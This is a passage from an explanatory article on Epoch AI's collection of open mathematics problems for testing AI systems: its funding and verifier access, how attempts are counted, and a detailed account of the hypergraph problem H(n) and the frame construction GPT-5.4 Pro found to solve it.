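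OpenAI's October release contradicted this prediction within three months. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, or 21%, and describe most of the results as general proofs. One paper, on the zeros of the function in the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long. AI can do much more than find examples, but it is harder to say whether it is equally good at finding them and at writing general proofs. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and comparing success rates would require knowing how many of those called for a counterexample.

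Epoch feared that the bias toward constructions could make AI seem better at mathematics in general than it is. That could still happen, but a list of constructions also leaves out many of the general theorems that AI has begun to prove.

### Who pays, and who can use the verifiers

The prompts are public, so anyone can work on the problems. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, and a solver who has not bought access has to email the answer to Epoch, which runs the verifier. Most of the project's costs are payments to mathematicians. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the collection with a grant, and Epoch argues that buyers should help pay for new problems because every solution uses up a problem.

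Any organisation can buy access, and Epoch has committed to treating all buyers the same and giving none exclusive rights. A buyer must tell Epoch and the contributor whenever a verifier accepts an answer, and all three then share the right to publish it. Epoch lists OpenAI as the only buyer so far.

This matters partly because of an earlier dispute over Tiers 1–4. Epoch announced that benchmark in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. It disclosed the funding only in December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of just over 25%. Models such as OpenAI's own GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored less than 2%. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that a contractor for Epoch complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection. A reader replying to the post, *FrontierMath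 was funded by OpenAI*, called the arrangement "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest".

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on them. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Meyer's colleague Jeremy Kahn that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful" from a scientific point of view. Marcus wanted OpenAI to explain how it had used its access.

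Epoch gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and Epoch could not name OpenAI publicly without its permission. But Epoch conceded that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose sponsorship publicly without being asked.

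Epoch AI has kept the public part of that promise here by naming OpenAI as a buyer on the collection's main page. It also stresses that it develops the collection independently and is the sole owner. OpenAI therefore has no say over who sees the problems, and it can't obtain solutions in advance because there are none.

Epoch still has a financial interest, because it reports on OpenAI's models while taking money from OpenAI. Access to the verifier could also give a company an advantage, since it can test as many candidate answers as it likes on its own machines, and could even train a model against the program, while other solvers have to wait for a reply to an email. This hardly matters for the simpler problems, because anyone can write a program that checks a Hadamard matrix. It matters more when a verifier is complicated or, like the one for knots, contains hidden test cases. Buyers have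 to report only successes, so outsiders can't know how many failed attempts came before one.

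## How models are tested and how a solution is counted

Epoch AI also runs its own tests, in which it can count the failures. It began in January 2026 by pasting the prompts into the web apps of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Epoch AI believed that simple prompting like this often gets a model's best performance.

Some problems came in three versions. For the hypergraph problem, the warm-up required a hypergraph with at least 64 points that met certain conditions, and mathematicians already knew how to build one. The middle version required at least 66 points under the same conditions, which nobody had managed. The full problem required an algorithm that would beat the known constructions at all but the smallest sizes.

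GPT-5.2 Pro failed all three versions, according to an early version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, although the two models could generally do the warm-ups. On the open problems, they sometimes fell back on numerical optimisation and sometimes gave up. A failed numerical search is some evidence about a model's mathematical ability, even when the problem needs an idea instead, whereas giving up at once shows only that the model did not attempt the problem under that prompt. To allow longer attempts, Epoch was building a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and sets its limits.

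### Four attempts per problem

Epoch AI's July 2026 scaffold lets a model run Python code, use a command line and search the web. In each attempt the model can produce up to one million tokens, which are words and word fragments. If the work grows too long for the model to process at once, the model condenses it and continues. Epoch runs four attempts at each problem, or 200 for a set of 50. It typically tests the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around the time of their release, and adds others at its discretion.

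Four attempts can easily miss a model that succeeds rarely. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. The same calculation for other success rates gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that all four attempts fail |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 32% |
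| 50% | 6% |

Epoch would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success from the model with a 10% success rate. A single success shows that a model can solve a problem, but leaves its success rate very uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the hypergraph problem in one of its four attempts. If its true success rate is 25%, there is nearly a one-in-three chance that four more attempts would all fail.

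Failures on many problems are more informative. If a model had a 10% chance per attempt on each of 20 problems, all 80 attempts (four per problem) would fail only about once in 4,600 such tests. A model that failed all 80 would very probably not have a 10% chance on most of the problems, though it might on two or three.

Epoch AI has found in other tests that extra attempts can produce more solutions. When it ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4, one of those runs solved a problem that no model had solved before. On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems in the official run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per problem. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. It solved one of them in two of four attempts and the other two in one of three attempts each.

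Each of those extra solutions cost between $363 and $1,384, so several attempts at $300 each would probably have missed them too. The million-token limit could also cause the test to miss solutions. But larger budgets are expensive. Epoch used over $220,000 of computing on all its attempts with Astra, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

Results also depend on how people prompt a model. GPT-5.4 Pro solved nothing in Epoch AI's own test in March 2026, but it solved the hypergraph problem later that month when people outside Epoch prompted it. In July, Epoch AI said it hoped to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics and to publish any useful code.

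### From an accepted answer to the total

When a verifier accepts an AI system's answer, Epoch records this on the problem's page, but it includes the problem in its total of solved problems only after a mathematician has confirmed the solution.

Running the verifier first saves mathematicians a lot of reading. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty referees marked AI-written proofs by hand, with two or three reading each of the 39 submissions. The organisers would have to repeat this effort for every new system. With two referees per attempt, Epoch's 200 attempts with a single model would require 400 reviews. By running the verifier first, Epoch needs a mathematician only for the answers it accepts.

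Confirming a solution can take weeks. One problem rated Solid Result concerns the 2-adic numbers, a number system in which two numbers are close together if a high power of 2 divides their difference. The absolute Galois group of this system combines the Galois groups of all the polynomials over it. The task in Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* is to describe the group by generators and the relations between them. Mathematicians already had such a description for the corresponding number system of every other prime.

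On 9 June 2026, David Roe, who contributed the problem, obtained an answer from Claude Fable 5 that the verifier accepted. On 24 June, David Turturean sent in another, from GPT-5.5 Pro with his own scaffold. As of 6 July, Epoch AI thought the answers were likely correct but was still waiting for a proof, because this verifier provides only strong evidence. Fable was unavailable, so Roe and Turturean were testing whether GPT-5.5 Pro could prove its own answer. They have since written up the solution. Epoch now marks the problem as solved by AI and credits Claude Fable 5 as the first solver.

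Once a problem counts as solved, Epoch retires it, since its answer is now public. If people solve a problem without AI, the AI total stays the same. (Since September 2026, a separate label has covered solutions that people and AI reached together.)

When a problem requires beating a record, Epoch AI counts only the first improvement. The elliptic curve problem required a curve of rank at least 30. A team has now found one, so a curve of rank 31 would not count as another solution. Epoch reasons that mathematicians had worked hard to beat the original record but have typically given the new one less attention, so it is harder to judge the significance of beating it. By default, Epoch will still test models against new records, but unofficially. If AI breaks the original record with a simple improvement that everyone had overlooked, the solution still counts, and Epoch promises to note on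 the problem's page that the improvement was of this kind.

### Why no model gets a percentage

The total includes successes by any AI system, regardless of who ran it or how much they spent, so dividing it by 50 would not give the success rate of any one model.

Retiring problems also makes it hard to compare models. Suppose one model solves 5 of the 50 problems and its successor solves 3 of the remaining 45. Their success rates are 10% and 7%, but the successor may be much better, because it was never tested on the five problems that proved easiest.

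Epoch AI does report percentage scores for FrontierMath Erdős, because every model gets the same 68 problems and the same budget, without internet access. In the first round, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored 0%. But once somebody publishes a solution, later models may learn it in training. Mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Epoch AI suggests comparing later models only on problems that nobody had solved when their training data ended, so fair comparisons will rest on fewer problems as more are solved.

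For its own open problems, Epoch reports what AI has solved at each level of significance. As of March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, AI had solved one problem, rated Moderately Interesting. This is less convenient than a percentage, but a percentage would give that problem the same weight as a Breakthrough.

Nobody knows the highest total that AI could reach. Epoch roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the 50 problems have no solution, which would put the maximum between 30 and 45. A total of 30 could then mean that AI had solved every solvable problem, or only two thirds of them. In his commentary for Epoch AI, Daniel Litt concludes that we will never know when the collection is saturated.

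The pace of solutions may be misleading too. Litt expects AI to solve a number of mostly easier problems over the next months and years, followed by a lull. Thomas Bloom expects new models to bring batches of solutions with long quiet periods in between. If they are right, a year without new solutions would not by itself show that AI had stopped improving.

Bloom does not think any number can capture progress on the collection. He urges readers to study the methods and ask whether they are new, help with other problems, or change how mathematicians understand a field. Answering these questions may take years or decades. Most people can't judge the methods, so they will have to rely on the notability tiers and on what mathematicians write about each solution.

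### The failures readers no longer see

Until 27 June 2026, Epoch AI also displayed failed attempts on its website. The early version of the hypergraph page had a table listing each model tested, the version of the problem it tried and whether it succeeded, with a column for the logs. Epoch AI gave no reason in its changelog for stopping, but said it would still report solutions and notable partial progress. In September, it also stopped adding incremental results to the page for the book problem.

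Readers can therefore no longer tell whether many models have failed at an unsolved problem or hardly any have tried it. They also cannot see whether a model gave up, ran out of tokens or made a mathematical error, which was the most useful information from the pilot tests.

This conflicts with one of the collection's stated purposes, to supply a denominator for AI's successes. The list still shows how many problems remain unsolved, but not how many attempts AI systems have made. Adamczewski and Bloom criticise announcements of AI solutions for offering "a numerator without a denominator", and that criticism now applies in part to Epoch's website. Epoch has been more open about FrontierMath Erdős, publishing the code, the budget and the number of unsuccessful attempts.

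### Five caveats published in advance

In January 2026, Epoch AI listed five reasons why a future solution might be less impressive than it looked:

- Human collaboration: an AI system may work out some examples, and a person may then find the general solution. The mathematics is worth just as much, but it is weaker evidence of what AI can do. Epoch cares most about who supplied the conceptual part.
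- Prior art: if an old result already contained most of the solution, the AI system would deserve credit for finding and using it, but much less for original mathematics. Adapting known results in new ways needs no such caveat, since mathematicians do this all the time.
- Conventional computing power: an answer from a huge search is still correct, but it is weaker evidence of mathematical insight.
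- A misspecified verifier: this can undermine the solution itself, because the original question may still be open. Epoch promised to report such cases and to correct the verifier where possible.
- Sample bias: if AI is unusually good at problems that a program can check, the solution keeps its full value but is a poor guide to AI's ability in other areas of mathematics.

Listing the caveats early makes it harder to invent an excuse later. But Epoch did not say how much human help or computing power would be too much, so people can still disagree about whether a caveat applies. In August 2026 a team using Claude found a Hadamard matrix of order 668. Ion Nechita, in *New Hadamard matrices*, made a rough guess that the method combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and a scaffold that kept optimising until an exact solution appeared. Even if he is right, it isn't clear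 how much the computing power should count against the result. Epoch had chosen problems that brute force alone was unlikely to solve, but it admitted that nobody had tried industrial-scale computing on most of them.

Solutions also differ in how much they rely on prior art. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a model may reproduce a solution from its training data or recombine known techniques in a way that amounts to real research, and that it can be hard to tell where a particular solution falls between the two. A record of the model's web searches would help, but it would not show what the model learned in training. Epoch depends on outside solvers to disclose how much computing they used, how many attempts they made and what help they gave the model.

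## The hypergraph problem and what was known about it

Will Brian, an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed the problem that GPT-5.4 Pro solved. The task is to build large hypergraphs that avoid a certain pattern. A hypergraph consists of points, called vertices, and subsets of those points, called edges. An edge may contain any number of vertices, and edges may overlap.

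A hypergraph contains the pattern if some of its edges can be chosen so that at least *n* vertices each lie in exactly one chosen edge. In *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, Brian and Larson (2019) call this a partition of size *n*. The name fits because the chosen edges divide those vertices among themselves without overlap.

The hypergraph with vertices r, a and b and edges {r, a} and {r, b} has three vertices but no partition larger than 2. Choosing one edge gives two vertices that lie in exactly one chosen edge. Choosing both edges also gives two, a and b, because r lies in both.

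H(*n*) is the largest number of vertices a hypergraph can have if every vertex lies in some edge and no partition is larger than *n*. Without the first condition, H(*n*) would be infinite, because one could add any number of vertices that lie in no edge. The example shows that H(2) is at least 3, and its exact value is 3.

This is a problem in Ramsey theory, which studies how large a structure must be before it has to contain an orderly part. Here the structure is a hypergraph and the orderly part is a partition, whereas the problem about books concerned a colouring and a book of one colour. Every hypergraph with more than H(*n*) vertices, each in at least one edge, contains a partition larger than *n*. Raising the lower bound on H(*n*) requires constructing a larger hypergraph without such a partition, so the problem suited a collection that asks for concrete objects.

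### Where the question came from

Brian and Larson were studying infinite series. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … converges to about 0.69, but only because its positive and negative terms keep cancelling. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent. Keeping only the terms in certain positions can make the sum go to either infinity or minus infinity.

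It is harder to do this to several series at once with the same positions. Brian (2018), in *Three conditionally convergent series*, gives a short argument for two series. He sorts the positions into four groups by the signs of the two terms there, and shows that one of the groups, or a union of two of them, sends both series to infinity.

For three series, sorting by sign is not always enough. Let the first series be the one above. Let the second be 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − … with its terms in the odd positions and zeros elsewhere, and the third 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − … with its terms in the even positions and zeros elsewhere. Sending the second series to infinity requires keeping many odd positions, where the first series is positive, while sending the third to infinity requires keeping many even positions, where the first is negative. To send the first series to infinity as well, the choice has to make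 either its positive or its negative terms consistently outweigh the others. Brian proved that some choice works for any three series, but an example by the mathematician Nazarov shows that this can fail for four.

This surprised Brian. The question had come up in set theory, where he and his colleagues wanted to know how many series it takes before no single choice can send them all to infinity. The answer was four, though they had expected an uncountable infinity. He and Larson then asked how many series in a large collection a single choice can always send to infinity.

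Hypergraphs give a partial answer. Each series is a vertex. A set of positions is tame if, in every series, the positive terms or the negative terms at those positions have a finite sum. The sum of a series over a tame set can therefore go to infinity in only one direction. Each tame set defines an edge containing the series whose sums over that set are infinite, and every series lies in at least one such edge.

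When several tame sets are combined into one, a series still goes to infinity if exactly one of them sends it there, because the others add only a finite amount. If two of them do, one may push the series up and the other down, so they may cancel. Only the series in exactly one of the chosen edges are therefore certain to go to infinity, and a large partition gives one choice of positions that works for many series. For example, H(3) = 5, so for any six series, some choice of positions sends at least four to infinity.

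Brian and Larson prove a more general version about ideals. An ideal is a collection of sets regarded as small. It includes every finite set, every subset of a small set, and the union of any two small sets. A series gives two ideals. In one, a set of positions is small if the positive terms there have a finite sum, and in the other, it is small if the negative terms do. These two ideals are incompatible, meaning that some set is small in one sense while its complement is small in the other. A set of positions chooses between the two ideals if it is small in exactly one sense, and it then sends the series to infinity.

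The hypergraph method can underestimate what is possible for series. It guarantees only three out of any four, although Brian had shown that one can always send three out of three to infinity. A smaller upper bound on H(*n*) would give a better guarantee for series, but a larger lower bound, which is what Epoch asked for, would show only that this method cannot give a much better guarantee. A solution could therefore leave the original questions about series unsettled.

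Computer scientists had studied almost the same task as the unique coverage problem. One application is choosing which wireless base stations to switch on. A customer within range of two active stations gets poor service because of interference, so the aim is to have as many customers as possible within range of exactly one. If the stations are edges and the customers are vertices, this is a search for the largest partition. *Maximum Unique Coverage on Streams* (Cervenjak, Gan and colleagues, 2024) also lists radio broadcasting and the pricing of goods as applications, and *Wireless Expanders* (2018) treats a version called the Spokesman Election problem.

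### A lower bound from trees

Brian and Larson's lower bound is a sequence that one computes from its own earlier terms. The first term, k_1, is 1. For a larger *n*, let *p* be ⌊*n*/2⌋, which means half of *n* rounded down, and let *q* be the rest, *n* − *p*. Then

k_n = p + k_p + k_q

For *n* = 2 the rule gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, for *n* = 3 it gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, and for *n* = 4 it gives 2 + 3 + 3 = 8.

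Each term counts the vertices of a tree. The tree for *n* = 1 is a single vertex. The tree for a larger *n* begins with ⌊*n*/2⌋ vertices in a line, starting with the root, and the last of these forks into the trees for ⌊*n*/2⌋ and ⌈*n*/2⌉. The edges of the hypergraph are the paths from the root to the tips. The tree for *n* = 2 is the example with r, a and b, where r is the root.

The tree for *n* = 4 has eight vertices and is the example in Epoch AI's problem statement. Its edges are {1,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,5}, {4,5,6,7} and {4,5,6,8}. Vertices 4 and 5 form the stem, which forks to 3 and 6. Vertex 3 then forks to 1 and 2, and vertex 6 forks to 7 and 8. If we choose all four edges, only the tips 1, 2, 7 and 8 count. If we choose only the first and third edges, vertices 1, 3, 6 and 7 count. No choice gives more than four.

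The general proof works up from smaller trees to larger ones. Suppose that the two smaller trees have no partition larger than their own halves of *n*, and choose any set of paths in the large tree. There are two cases:

- If the paths go into both smaller trees, every vertex on the stem lies in at least two of them, so the stem contributes nothing. The smaller trees contribute at most one half of *n* each, which makes *n* in total.
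- If all the paths go into the same smaller tree, the other one contributes nothing. The stem contributes at most ⌊*n*/2⌋ and the smaller tree at most the larger half of *n*, which again makes at most *n*.

The stem is therefore as long as this argument allows. It adds ⌊*n*/2⌋ vertices to the hypergraph, but they count only if the chosen paths leave out one of the two branches.

When *n* is a power of 2, the recursion gives exactly *n* + ½*n* log₂ *n*. For *n* = 16, this is 16 + 8 × 4 = 48. In general, k_n grows like ½*n* log₂ *n*, a little faster than *n*.

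### An upper bound from deleting edges

H(*n*) is finite, though this isn't obvious. Given a finite hypergraph with no partition larger than *n*, we can remove edges, keeping every vertex in at least one edge, until no more can be removed. Each remaining edge then contains a vertex that lies in no other edge. Choosing all the remaining edges therefore gives a partition with at least one vertex per edge, so there are at most *n* edges. Each edge also has at most *n* vertices, because a single edge forms a partition of its own size. The hypergraph therefore has at most *n* × *n* vertices.

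Brian and Larson improve this to

H(n) ≤ n(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

They consider all the ways of deleting a given number of edges and average the number of vertices left in exactly one edge. This average can't exceed *n*, because those vertices form a partition. Doing this for each number of deletions gives *n* inequalities, which they combine using weights from Pascal's triangle.

Suppose we delete the edges one at a time in random order. When *m* edges remain, at most *n* vertices lie in exactly one of them, and only these vertices can lose their last edge in the next deletion. Each has a 1/*m* chance of doing so, so on average at most *n*/*m* vertices lose their last edge. There are at most *n* edges to begin with, and every vertex has lost its last edge once they are all deleted. The total number of vertices is therefore at most *n*/*n* + *n*/(*n* − 1) + … + *n*/2 + *n*/1, which is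 the bound above.

For *n* = 4 the sum is 1 + 4/3 + 2 + 4, or about 8.3. A hypergraph has a whole number of vertices, so H(4) is at most 8. Since k_4 is also 8, the tree is as good as possible and H(4) = 8.

Cervenjak and colleagues reach the same bound without averaging. Their algorithm always deletes the edge that strands the fewest vertices, and that number can't be more than the average. The proof is a short induction. They wanted the result for a different purpose, to show that a simple procedure always finds a reasonably good set of base stations.

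### The gap between the bounds

The two bounds agree for *n* up to 4. For *n* = 5 they allow 10 or 11, and Brian and Larson ruled out 11 by going through cases. For *n* = 6 they allow 13 or 14. The tree is not the best possible here, because Brian and Larson found two hypergraphs with 14 vertices and six edges. Checking such a hypergraph means trying all 64 selections of its edges, which they say a patient person can do by hand.

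When Brian wrote the problem statement for Epoch AI, the last known exact value was H(7) = 17, one more than k_7. Lauren Ostrea, an undergraduate, found it in 2022 with a Java program that searched for hypergraphs with 17 and 18 vertices. The program had to run overnight to show that none with 18 exists.

A search like this soon becomes infeasible. Brian estimated that there are about 3.3 × 10¹⁶³ candidates with 45 vertices at *n* = 15, under the optimistic assumption that every edge has 14 or 15 vertices. A machine that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need around 10¹³⁸ years.

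The one improvement for larger *n* came in 2021, when Jacob Page, Brian's master's student, arranged the vertices in layers instead of a tree. In *Improved Bounds on a Combinatorial Problem*, Page (2021) writes *n* as 2ᵏ + *m*, where *m* lies between 2 and 2ᵏ + 1. The top layer has *n* vertices, each of the next *k* layers has ⌊*n*/2⌋, and the bottom is a chain of *m* vertices. For *n* = 20, which is 2⁴ + 4, this gives 20 + 4 × 10 + 4 = 64 vertices, while the tree has 60.

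The bounds for a few values of *n* from Brian's problem statement show how uneven the improvement is:

| *n* | Tree bound k_n | Page's bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 43 | 43 | 49 |
| 16 | 48 | 48 | 54 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 | 71 |
| 24 | 76 | 80 | 90 |
| 30 | 101 | 104 | 119 |

Page's layers give no improvement when *n* is close to a power of 2. For other *n*, the improvement is small compared with the total. Both constructions grow like ½*n* log₂ *n*, so the ratio between them approaches 1 as *n* increases.

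The upper bound grows like *n* ln *n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Since log₂ *n* = ln *n* / ln 2, the tree bound grows like *n* ln *n* / (2 ln 2). The ratio of the upper bound to the tree bound therefore approaches 2 ln 2, or about 1.386, as *n* grows. It approaches this value slowly, from about 1.18 at *n* = 20 to only about 1.31 when *n* is around a million.

So H(*n*) was known to grow in proportion to *n* ln *n*, but the constant was unknown. In their paper, Brian and Larson conjectured that the constant in the upper bound is correct. If so, trees fall short of H(*n*) by more than a quarter when *n* is large, and much better hypergraphs must exist.

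In the problem statement for Epoch AI, Brian gives several reasons for suspecting the lower bound. The tree is optimal at *n* = 5, where the bounds first disagree, but not at *n* = 6 or *n* = 7, and Page's layers had beaten it for most larger *n*. Brian also says that the upper bound was much harder to prove, whereas the proof of the lower bound felt coarse and inefficient. This last reason is weaker, because Cervenjak and colleagues' proof shows that the upper bound isn't very hard to prove either. Brian nevertheless reports a consensus that improving either bound would require "some kind of conceptual breakthrough".

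### What Epoch asked for

The prompt for the full problem defines H(*n*) and gives the recursion for k_n. The solver must prove by construction that H(*n*) is at least *c* times k_n for some fixed *c* greater than 1. The improvement may fail for small *n*, but it must already hold at *n* = 15. The solver submits a Python function that takes *n* and returns the edges of a suitable hypergraph as text. For *n* up to 100, the function must finish within ten minutes on a typical laptop.

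This is weaker than Brian and Larson's conjecture that the factor can get arbitrarily close to 1.386 when *n* is large enough. Epoch AI described the problem as a conjecture from Brian and Larson's paper when it announced the solution, but any factor above 1 would have satisfied the prompt. If the factor *c* had to hold from *n* = 15 onwards, it could be at most 1.125, because at *n* = 16 the tree has 48 vertices and no hypergraph can have more than 54.

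Page's construction doesn't meet the prompt's conditions, because it only equals k_n at *n* = 15 and its advantage shrinks as *n* grows. Epoch required improvement by a fixed factor, which excluded constructions that only add a few vertices at some values of *n*.

The two easier versions both concern *n* = 20. The warm-up asks for a hypergraph with at least 64 vertices, at most 20 edges and no partition larger than 20. The tree for *n* = 20 has only 60 vertices, so a model had to find Page's construction or something equally good. GPT-5.2 Pro's failure on the warm-up is easier to understand given that the known answer was in a master's thesis and the recursion in the full prompt does not lead to it.

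The single challenge raises the target to 66. In his statement for Epoch AI, Brian explains that he set it more than one vertex above the record so that the improvement would not look trivial in hindsight. He also wanted to stay well below the upper limit of 71, in case no such hypergraph existed.

A solution to the full problem doesn't necessarily solve the single challenge. With *c* = 1.02, for instance, the full problem requires only 62 vertices at *n* = 20, too few even for the warm-up. GPT-5.4 Pro's solution gives 65, according to *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a computer-checked version of its proof. That was enough for the full problem but one vertex short of the single challenge.

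The property is easy to check only for small hypergraphs, although Epoch AI's page describes it as easy to check and difficult to find. With 20 edges there are about a million selections, which a computer can try quickly. With 100 edges there are about 10³⁰, so a verifier that tries every selection can handle only the smaller cases. Cervenjak and colleagues cite results showing that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best selection for every hypergraph. The ten-minute limit applies only to producing the hypergraph.

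### How Brian rated it

Brian filled in the same questionnaire as the other contributors. Epoch has since removed all his answers except the notability rating from the problem's page, but an archived copy preserves them. He thought about ten mathematicians knew the problem very well and 5–10 had made a serious attempt. He guessed an expert would need one to three months, and he gave a 95–99% chance that the problem was solvable as stated.

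He rated a solution as moderately interesting and expected it to appear in a standard specialty journal. He also thought it fairly likely to lead to more mathematics, because the problem was rich enough that most solutions should open new lines of research.

The estimate of 5–10 attempts is the same as for the M23 problem, but about a hundred people knew that problem well. Far fewer knew the hypergraph problem, and at least half of them had tried to solve it. In his statement, Brian names five other people who had worked on H(*n*) or taken an interest in it or in the related questions about series: Larson, Page, Ostrea, Jörg Brendle and Tristan van der Vlugt. Page and Ostrea were students at the time. Larson had returned to the problem on and off since the paper appeared, and Epoch AI says that he and Brian had tried several times and failed.

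The figure of ten may also be too low, because it presumably includes only people who knew the problem in Brian and Larson's form, and not the computer scientists who had worked on unique coverage. These computer scientists were mostly looking for fast algorithms rather than the exact constant in H(*n*), but they had studied the same objects and had a shorter proof of the upper bound.

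## What GPT-5.4 Pro constructed and why it works

GPT-5.4 Pro found hypergraphs that branch into many parts at a time, whereas Brian and Larson's trees always fork into two. Improving on the trees by any fixed factor above 1 would have solved the problem. The new hypergraphs beat them by any factor below 2 ln 2 (about 1.386) once *n* is large enough. Together with the known upper bound, which rules out a larger factor, this proves the conjecture that H(*n*) grows like *n* ln *n*.

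### Frames and substitution

The easiest way to get a hypergraph for a large *n* is to put smaller ones side by side. If two hypergraphs each have no partition larger than 6, then together they have no partition larger than 12. The combined hypergraph has only as many vertices as the smaller ones in total, so with this method alone H(*n*) would grow no faster than *n*. Any faster growth has to come from extra vertices that the smaller hypergraphs share.

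The smaller hypergraphs are called blocks, and a block's budget is the largest partition it may contain. A connecting vertex joins two or more blocks and lies in every edge of those blocks. The stem of a tree consists of ⌊*n*/2⌋ connecting vertices, which join its two branches. A connecting vertex counts towards a partition only if the selection includes exactly one edge in total from the blocks it joins.

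The difficulty is to add as many connecting vertices as possible without creating a partition larger than the total budget. In the transcript that Epoch AI published, GPT-5.4 Pro does this with a small pattern called a frame. A frame for *t* blocks with budgets *n*₁, …, *n*ₜ is itself a hypergraph with *t* edges, one for each block. Edge *i* has *n*ᵢ private vertices, which lie in no other edge, and the remaining vertices each lie in two or more edges. For every group T of edges and every selection of edges from T, the number of vertices that lie in exactly one selected edge and in no edge outside T must also not exceed the sum of the budgets in T.

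Substitution turns a frame into a larger hypergraph by replacing the private vertices of each edge with a block that has the same budget, and turning the shared vertices into connecting vertices. The substitution theorem is that the larger hypergraph has no partition larger than *n*₁ + … + *n*ₜ.

To prove it, take any selection of edges from the finished hypergraph and look at how many of them fall in each block:

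- If a block contains two or more selected edges, it contributes at most its budget. Any connecting vertex that joins it to other blocks lies in at least two selected edges, so it doesn't count.
- Let T be the group of all the other blocks, each of which contains one selected edge or none. A single edge contributes at most its block's budget, which is the number of private vertices that the block replaced. The blocks in T and the connecting vertices that join only blocks in T therefore contribute no more than the frame would. By the frame condition, this is at most the sum of the budgets in T.

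The two contributions add up to at most the total budget. The condition has to hold for every group T because the blocks outside T may have used their whole budgets, leaving none for the blocks in T.

The tree is the case with two blocks. If their budgets are *a* and *b*, the frame can have as many shared vertices as the smaller budget. Splitting *n* as evenly as possible then gives the recursion for k_n.

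### A case small enough to check by hand

Three blocks with budget 2 each give *n* = 6. Each block can be the hypergraph with vertices r, a and b and edges {r, a} and {r, b}. The construction adds one connecting vertex for each of the three pairs of blocks and two more that join all three blocks, for a total of 9 + 3 + 2 = 14 vertices and six edges.

There are 64 ways to select edges, but only the number selected in each block matters. Apart from the empty selection, this leaves nine cases:

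| Edges selected in the three blocks | Vertices counted inside blocks | Connecting vertices counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the first row, for example, the selected edge contains two vertices of its own block. The two connecting vertices that join this block to one other block also count, as do the two that join all three blocks.

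No total exceeds 6, so this hypergraph does as well as the two that Brian and Larson found for *n* = 6. Brian and Larson had no general rule for extending theirs to larger *n*.

### What the tree wastes

In his comment for Epoch AI, Will Brian says the solution "eliminates an inefficiency in our lower-bound construction". He doesn't say what the inefficiency is, but a comparison at *n* = 12 suggests what it might be.

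The tree for *n* = 12 has four blocks, each with budget 3. Three connecting vertices join blocks 1 and 2, three join blocks 3 and 4, and six join all four, for a total of 12 connecting vertices. If we select one edge with three vertices from block 1 and another from block 3, the edges contribute six vertices from inside the blocks and the connecting vertices of the two pairs contribute six more, which uses the whole budget of 12. If the two edges instead come from blocks in the same pair, such as blocks 1 and 2, no connecting vertex counts, so the total is only 6 and half the budget is unused.

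GPT-5.4 Pro's first answer uses a frame that treats all four blocks alike. It has one connecting vertex for each of the six pairs of blocks, one for each of the four groups of three, and three that join all four blocks, which makes 13. Now select an edge with three vertices from each of some of the blocks:

- One block: 3 vertices from the block, 3 from pairs, 3 from groups of three and 3 from the whole set, or 12 in total.
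- Two blocks: 6 from the blocks, 4 from pairs and 2 from groups of three, again 12.
- Three blocks: 9 from the blocks and 3 from pairs, again 12.
- Four blocks: 12 from the blocks and none from the connecting vertices.

Every such selection uses the budget exactly. With trees for *n* = 3 as the blocks, the new hypergraph has 4 × 5 + 13 = 33 vertices, compared with 32 for the tree.

The replacement adds only one vertex, but it can be repeated at every scale. In a hypergraph for a very large *n*, each of the four blocks contains four smaller blocks, and so on. At each level, the frame has 13 connecting vertices where the tree has 12, so the ratio of the two hypergraphs' vertex counts approaches 13/12, a gain of about 8%.

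### The Lubell frames

Later in the same conversation, GPT-5.4 Pro extended this frame from four blocks to any number. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, by the company Math, Inc., calls the resulting patterns Lubell frames. The name presumably refers to David Lubell, who used similar weights in a 1966 proof about families of sets.

Take *t* blocks, each with budget B. For every set of *s* blocks, where *s* is at least 2, add

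B / C(t − 1, s − 1)

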